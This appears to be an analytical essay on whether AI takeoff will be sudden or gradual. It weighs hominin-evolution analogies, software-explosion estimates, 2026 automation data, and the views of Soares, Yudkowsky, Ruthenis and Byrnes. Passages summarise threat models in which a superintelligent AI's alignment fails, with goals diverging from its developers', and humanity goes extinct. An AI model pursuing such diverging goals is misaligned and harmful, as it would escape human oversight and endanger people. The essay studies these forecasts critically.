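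The brain's efficiency therefore greatly affects the size of the explosion in this model but has very little effect on whether one starts. Davidson allowed for software to exceed it. After a reviewer objected that software might go further, he asked various people how efficiency could improve beyond the brain's level and by how much. He called the results especially speculative, and agreed with a critic that a much wider range would be fair and would make extremely large explosions more likely. In the AI Futures Model, limits usually have little effect on the time to superintelligence, because AI becomes superintelligent before it gets close to them.

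### Estimating *r* from fossils

Yudkowsky asked about returns on cognitive reinvestment, which *r* is meant to measure. His example of reinvested interest is the case where *r* is exactly 1. But he looked for evidence in hominin brains, while Ho and Whitfill looked at AI papers and algorithms.

One can calculate an *r* for hominins, but the answer depends heavily on when one starts counting. If ability starts from zero and rises in a straight line under constant selection, doubling the time doubles the ability, so *r* is 1. If one instead counts selection since the first neurons, 500 million years ago, the six million years since the split from chimpanzees added only about 1.2 percent to the total, yet brains tripled in size, which gives an *r* of about 90. The strength of selection at each stage is also unclear.

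The newer evidence is better because it comes from the kind of research that AI would take over, and researchers can update it as algorithms improve. But it still requires a long extrapolation. Economists developed these equations for workforces that grew by a few percent a year, whereas full automation could multiply the workforce by a hundred within months or years. Ho and Whitfill's data can't show whether *r* would stay the same during such an increase, just as the growth of hominin brains under natural selection couldn't show what would happen once a mind redesigned itself.

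### Automation in late 2026

AI companies are already automating much of their research. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. OpenAI said the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

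Such figures overstate the effect on speed, because people still do the remaining work. In Davidson's 2023 formula, automating 26 percent of tasks makes research about 1.4 to 2.5 times as productive. That range is consistent with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and with a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. However, Anthropic reported a figure of about 4 for Claude Mythos Preview.

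The evidence on research taste is mixed. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks where the right answer can be checked. But on a test of judging AI safety research proposals, most leading models did no better than chance, while experts agreed with the reference answers 77 percent of the time. GPT-6 also failed some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced staff had solved. If taste improves only where a computer can check the answer, AI might greatly speed up the search for more efficient algorithms without becoming much better at choosing what to study.

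In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it leads to superintelligence. They expect AI to change society only as fast as people and organisations adapt, which is slower than AI improves.

Slow adoption by institutions is a good reason to expect a slow takeoff in AI's effects, but a weaker reason to expect one in its abilities. An AI company can use a new model in its own research before hospitals or banks reorganise to use it. Institutions could slow that research directly, by regulating it or requiring pauses between models, and the AI Futures Project now says its forecasts assume nobody does. Slow adoption would also limit the revenue that pays for new chips, which would matter most if experiments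 turn out to be the bottleneck.

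## Claims of a threshold and a general reasoning core since 2022

Feedback from AI research could produce a fast takeoff whether or not human evolution is a good guide to AI. Several prominent writers still treat human evolution as one of the best reasons to expect a sudden change, but their arguments now differ, and some have dropped the parts that critics attacked most.

### The sharp left turn

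Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicted that some team will eventually train an AI whose abilities extend far beyond what it practised in training. The AI would master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less alone. It wouldn't need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

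Soares uses human history to support one claim about the speed of AI progress and another about AI's goals. On speed, he points out that humans broke sharply from earlier trends in what animals could do. With machines, they outdo every other species in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. On goals, he notes that natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, yet once humans could reason about reproduction, they invented condoms. He expects an AI's alignment to fail in the same way when its abilities suddenly broaden.

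The evidence about speed is weaker than it seems. Humans first flew in the eighteenth century, with much the same brains as people who had no machines, so the bend in the airspeed curve shows what accumulated knowledge can do. Soares listed the appeal to culture among critics' usual replies but chose not to argue the point there.

Soares also proposed a mechanism that doesn't depend on the comparison with apes. He argued that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, just as different piles of apples obey the same arithmetic. Training therefore pulls a system towards general competence, which he calls an attractor well, while nothing pulls it as strongly towards the goals its developers want. A later review, *Sharp Left Turn*, complained that many readers in the field had missed this mechanism.

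If the well exists, it explains why an AI would become competent in many fields, but not why this would happen quickly, because a well can have gently sloping sides. Soares thinks humans have fallen only a little way into it. Pope attributes the human jump to our ancestors no longer losing what each generation learned. His explanation is compatible with the well existing, but it removes much of the reason to think the sides are steep.

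### Thresholds in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. In an online supplement to the book, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they answer the title question with "Probably."

They make a careful version of the argument from apes. As Yudkowsky did in 2013, they describe the human brain as a larger, slightly improved version of the chimpanzee's, and add that it has no extra module for engineering. Since our ancestors' brains changed only gradually, they take the gap in ability between humans and chimpanzees as evidence of at least one threshold effect. They return to the example of nuclear fission, where a runaway reaction needs only a little more uranium, not a different kind of neutron.

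They don't claim to know what the human threshold was. It might have been communication, the ability to grasp abstract concepts, a mixture of things that each had to be good enough, or something nobody has thought of. They also concede much of the cultural reply by accepting that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, because AIs had some knowledge of both from the start. They suggest that AI may be missing some other piece, such as long-term memory, or that the critical point may come when AIs build smarter AIs.

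They raise the possibility that a model three or four times larger than today's would be enough, but their own figures for past models count against this. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion, by an unofficial estimate. That is roughly a thousandfold increase in four years, or about five quadruplings. Together they made an enormous difference, but no single quadrupling produced a gap between models like the one between chimpanzees and humans. The next one still could, but the size of the human brain is no particular reason to expect it.

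Yudkowsky and Soares say their main conclusion doesn't depend on thresholds, since AI would become just as dangerous if it surpassed people slowly. Thresholds matter to them because crossing one would leave less time to react. In their example, hominins took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to finish the journey. The example illustrates well how little warning an outside observer might get, but the last stretch was short because of technology, not a late improvement in brains.

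The book also uses evolution to argue about goals. Soares explained this argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking when the host asked why the helpfulness of chatbots shouldn't reassure us. Most critical discussion has been about this use of evolution. One critic objected that language models learn human concepts from an enormous amount of human writing before developers shape their behaviour, and that natural selection had no equivalent starting point. Another asked why the comparison should be with natural selection rather than selective breeding, which humans direct and which seems closer to what developers do.

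A third criticism bears more directly on a threshold in ability than the other two objections do. Critics argue that AI has crossed the human range over years instead of minutes, and that new models cost too much and improve too steadily during training for any one of them to gain a decisive lead. This counts against the most extreme forms of fast takeoff. It is weaker against the supplement, where Yudkowsky and Soares grant that progress looks incremental on some measures and say that a threshold could lie further along the same smooth curve.

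### Whether general intelligence is all or nothing

Thane Ruthenis made a stronger claim in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), arguing that a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, with nothing in between. He compared this to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out every possible computation given enough time and memory. A system that falls just short of Turing-completeness is fundamentally more limited, yet some extremely simple systems have it.

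Ruthenis considers a mind general if it can form a concept of any new kind of object and immediately use that concept to plan. For example, someone who has forgotten noughts and crosses but is given the rules and an hour to think will soon see that the centre square is valuable, without playing thousands of games. He thinks animals can't do this, and instead learn what a new fruit is and whether to eat it at the same time, by tasting it.

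Ruthenis doesn't think general intelligence would make an AI superhuman at once. Humans with modern-sized brains lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years. In an AI, the general mechanism might at first have few resources and rarely take control, so the system would look much like its predecessors. But today's models already have vast knowledge and computing power. If developers added the missing mechanism to such a model, Ruthenis thinks the model could become strongly superhuman within a few steps of a single training run.

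A commenter said that if no such threshold existed, he would expect animals' minds to differ more, people to generalize less well, and octopuses to often succeed at things in ways we couldn't work out. Instead, he argued, humans can eventually understand any animal's behaviour, while no animal can understand ours.

The commenter credited accumulated culture instead. Nature was probably as baffling to early humans as to other species, and other animals may learn and plan in ways similar to humans, but with far less knowledge. Any threshold like Turing-completeness may be so low that animals and computers crossed it long ago. Computer scientists have known of fully general planning methods for years but have gotten little practical use from them.

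Ruthenis granted that animals might have the general algorithm with poorer material to work on. This weakens his case considerably, because if a chimpanzee can have the algorithm and still achieve so little, the gap between apes and humans no longer shows what the algorithm adds. Another participant replied that if language needed no special ability, more species should have developed at least a rudimentary culture. That suggests our ancestors had some initial advantage, but it could have been small, with culture and brains then improving each other as in Muthukrishna and colleagues' simulation. The advantage might even have been physical, since hands suited to using tools would also have made learning from others more worthwhile.

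### Byrnes's simple core

Steven Byrnes has made the most detailed recent case for a sudden takeoff. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. He instead expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, built on principles like those of the brain.

Byrnes's evidence is the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He regards it as more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and has much the same design whether a region ends up handling vision, language or movement. Many neuroscientists have theories of what its layers do, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what a real cortex does. Even if other parts of the brain matter more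 than he thinks, the instructions for the whole brain have to fit in a fairly small genome.

Byrnes then notes that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and that humans went on to invent farming, computers and rockets without further changes to their brain design. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models lack it. In his view, developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

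Byrnes argues that a compact, very general learning algorithm must exist because people have one, and that AI would change abruptly when somebody found it. Writers who use the usual hominin analogy instead infer a jump in AI from the jump in human evolution. A person learning to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control improves within hours, and nobody has to redesign their brain first. Byrnes expects the same of the new kind of AI, whereas developers who want a language model to run a restaurant might have to collect restaurant records or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in.

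The argument is good evidence that better learning algorithms are possible, but it is less clear that they are simple or that language models lack the important part. A mouse genome is about as large as ours, and all mammals have a cortex, so neither genome size nor having a cortex can explain what is special about humans. One commenter on the essay cited a neuroscientist's view that machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. Several other designs for language models now perform about as well as the usual one, and the commenter took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another commenter suspected that language models are missing something like the brain regions beneath the cortex. If so, developers might be able to add it to existing models without a completely new approach.

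### From irrelevance to superintelligence

Byrnes's numbers are far outside the range most forecasters consider:

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Research needed to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time this takes | 0 to 2 years |
| Hardware to train and run a human-level system | About one gaming graphics card |
| Time until superintelligence (from 2025) | Probably 5 to 25 years |

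Byrnes contrasts the 30 person-years with the millions that he says *AI 2027* envisages for the same gap. His guess about hardware implies that the new system would need about a thousandth of the computation used for leading language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP, a fiftieth of the figure Cotra used for the brain activity of a human lifetime. Byrnes bases the guess on his views about what the brain computes and doesn't defend it in the essay. In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips, which might take the AI from a random starting point to adult human level in a couple of weeks.

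The gap is short partly because of where Byrnes starts measuring it. Few people will notice another approach until it does something language models can't, and language models can already do a lot. Byrnes thinks that by then most of the hard work will be done. He compares this to the game-playing program AlphaZero. Researchers needed a great deal of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more than extra training to take it from there to far beyond any human.

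Language models could start by imitating people, but a brain-like system would have to work most things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a sign language without having one to copy. Byrnes expects that any obstacle that could keep such a system from reaching superintelligence would already have kept it from becoming impressive.

None of this requires AI to improve itself. Byrnes uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

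rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort and skill that go into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve. If improvement gets ten times harder while automated researchers multiply the effort by a hundred, the rate of improvement rises tenfold. It also rises tenfold if the effort stays the same and improvement becomes ten times easier, which is what Byrnes expects once somebody finds the right approach. Thirty people could do 30 person-years of research in a year without any help from AI.

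He therefore thinks Yudkowsky put too much weight on AI doing AI research. He expects the new kind of AI to be good at most other things by the time it is good at AI research, so self-improvement will only shorten the end of a takeoff that was going to be fast anyway. For the same reason, evidence that chips or a few remaining human tasks would limit a software explosion barely changes his forecast.

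### What would slow it down

Christiano replies to this kind of scenario by extending his argument that valuable abilities appear early in weak or expensive forms. Before AI reaches human level, developers could copy AIs, speed them up and run larger versions to make up for whatever the AIs still do badly.

Byrnes answers that progress can be smooth only if something is slow to improve. If size, speed or the number of copies is easy to increase, it isn't the bottleneck. Someone who expects smooth progress therefore has to identify an obstacle that lets a new approach do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Byrnes can't think of one. He adds that researchers who get stuck on a detail can look for the answer in some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

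Ryan Greenblatt tried to meet this fair demand in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* by pointing to the efficiency of the algorithm. He argued that an early version of the new approach might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some tasks. He expected developers to train it in large data centres, perhaps combined with a language model, and researchers to take a while to close the efficiency gap with humans. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, he expected somebody to have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research.

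Greenblatt also disputed the lesson drawn from AlphaZero. He estimated that each tenfold increase in computation had raised its playing strength by two to four standard deviations on the scale of human Go players. Going from a skilled player to one far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times more computation, or one and a half to two and a half years if effective compute grows tenfold a year. For AI more generally, he expected only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top experts. At the same rate of compute growth, covering the same distance, about five and a half standard deviations, would take more than four and a half years.

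But these delays apply only if the new method begins near the limit of what developers can afford. If Byrnes is right that human-level AI needs about 2 × 10²² FLOP, 300 times more is 6 × 10²⁴, less than a third of what GPT-4 used. Several companies could make that whole increase immediately. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much computation the first impressive version will need, and neither the cortex nor the ape record provides an estimate of that.

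Another commenter argued against Byrnes that natural selection works in small steps that must each be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many separate improvements. If there were 20, researchers might find a few, build a weak or expensive form of general AI, and spend years looking for the rest. The commenter conceded that one of the 20 might provide most of the value. Someone else replied that people copying a finished machine may assemble its parts in a different order than its inventors did, and that a copied steam engine may not run until the last part is in place. Byrnes replied similarly that a partial brain-like system would do nothing that language models couldn't already do.

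That reply preserves his definition of the gap, but if unimpressive versions don't count, the period before the gap could last for decades and contain steady progress that specialists could follow. Researchers working on the new approach might then not be surprised, even though the public would be.

### The dispute over algorithmic progress

Language models seem to be a counterexample to Byrnes's argument. Their design is also fairly simple, yet researchers supposedly spent years finding improvements that together made training thousands of times more efficient. Byrnes addressed this in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), and in July 2026 he added a note to his earlier essay directing readers to it. He wrote that the popular account of a long tail of improvements is somewhat misleading, and that where it is true, the gains come from language models' dependence on data and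 computation, which brain-like AI would not share.

He relies heavily on a 2025 paper by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Earlier researchers had attributed a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations in small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. From other studies, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold. Multiplied together, these gains come to less than 100-fold, which leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

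Byrnes attributes most of the missing gain to the switch to transformers and to DeepMind's Chinchilla work, which corrected the balance between model size and training data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. Suppose the transformer's efficiency advantage over the older design is ten times greater in a large model than in a small one. If developers adopt transformers and then only make their models bigger, the usual method will show a tenfold gain in algorithms, even though the algorithms haven't improved since the switch. Apart from transformers and Chinchilla, Byrnes thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.

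As a check, he considers nanochat, a small language model that came seven years after GPT-2 and matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for about 1/600 of the cost. He suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5 and better training data for 8. These factors multiply to 600, but he didn't measure them and chose them to show that his account was plausible.

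Byrnes supports his own position with an assumption he associates with Christiano, that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency possible for a given approach, hardware and data. If so, researchers who found a better approach would soon get nearly everything it could offer, so it wouldn't improve slowly over many years.

The evidence is disputed. Byrnes says that he has never trained a language model and that the comparison is not very strong evidence either way. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate: the computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025, including gains from training done after the initial text-prediction stage. But developers can train small models on the output of larger ones, so matching a level of ability may take much less computation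 than reaching it first.

The history of transformers also fits gradual change better than Byrnes suggests. Researchers introduced the design in 2017, but producing the chatbots that surprised the public took about five more years and far more computing power. Byrnes attributes much of that delay to building data centres and training experts, which he thinks his new approach would hardly need. That claim again depends on his estimate for the gaming card.

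### The claims in 2026

Language models have kept doing things that were thought unlikely by people who believe they lack a general reasoning core. In 2023, Ruthenis wrote that they had many stored problem-solving methods but "zero fluid intelligence", meaning they could not work out genuinely new ones. He found their ideas stale and noted that they had made no scientific breakthroughs. The mathematical results of 2026 make that description hard to defend. However, he had said that inventing a new field of science would conclusively prove generality, and proving an old conjecture does not meet that standard.

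The ARC-AGI-3 test is more directly relevant, because a model has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9 percent. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called this a real advance in exploring new environments and learning to do so efficiently. MindStudio, a company that makes AI software, reports that the foundation nevertheless doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. MindStudio also notes that OpenAI ran Astra with a tool that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in the comparison had worked under less favourable conditions.

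Ruthenis had anticipated such results, arguing that success at a new game proves little because the game may resemble others in the training data. This could explain any single result, but it becomes less convincing as the range of tests grows. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 percent of games at its basic difficulty in six months. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on a test of using ordinary computer programs, taking about 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes per task.

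Ordinary professional work provides better evidence for the other side. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that Epoch AI staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged them as they would a colleague. In October, six models attempted 11 tasks, and the top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

Epoch published another round in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and were poor at picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. A model without a general reasoning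 core might well fail in these ways, because each task requires judgement about what is worth doing.

The scores, however, suggest that the approach hasn't stopped improving. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. If the two rounds are comparable, the leading score rose by 17 points within a month, although the number of tasks done fully to an employee's standard stayed at zero. The size of the increase is uncertain because there were few tasks.

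Progress has also remained uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index. If a single core accounted for most of a model's ability, one might expect the same model to lead on both, but differences in training can explain the split, just as people with similar general ability have different specialities.

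### What would count against each view

Soares said that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He couldn't specify those thresholds in advance and only hoped to recognize them. He admitted that, inconveniently, most of the warning signs he expected had already appeared, so people who doubted him in 2022 would probably keep doubting him until it was too late. Smooth progress is therefore weak evidence against his view at best, and other people have little they can use to check his forecast.

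Ruthenis's view has a similar problem. He thinks a weak general intelligence would be nearly impossible to distinguish from an advanced system that isn't generally intelligent, unless researchers could examine a system's internal workings much better than they could in 2023. His other evidence concerns animals and people, so developments in AI won't change it.

Byrnes's position is easier to prove wrong. If language models pass his test of building a large company without human help, his main premise is wrong. His account of takeoff would also fail if a brain-like AI did impressive work that language models couldn't, but then needed many years of further research to surpass people. If language models keep failing tasks like Epoch's, that would support his view of them, but it wouldn't show that a simple core exists or that an AI with one would need as little hardware as he expects.

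People who expect gradual progress have also made claims that events could disprove. Greenblatt gave about a 3 percent chance that a small team with fewer than 32 leading chips would take an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-funded group had built powerful AI. He gave about a 10 percent chance of a jump worth at least two years of progress before AI fully automates AI research. Either event would be a serious failure for the gradual view. He also treated the huge investment in AI as evidence for the gradual view, since Yudkowsky had not expected AI to have large economic effects before superintelligence. He thought this evidence should roughly halve the odds of the sudden view, lowering a 50 percent probability to 33 percent and a 90 percent probability to 82 percent.

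A deadline would make the disagreement easier to settle. One commenter suggested concluding that AI probably needs a new approach if language models haven't fully automated AI research by about 2030 to 2032, when growth in computing power and training data should have slowed. That failure would support Byrnes's doubts about language models, but it wouldn't show how quickly a new approach would improve.
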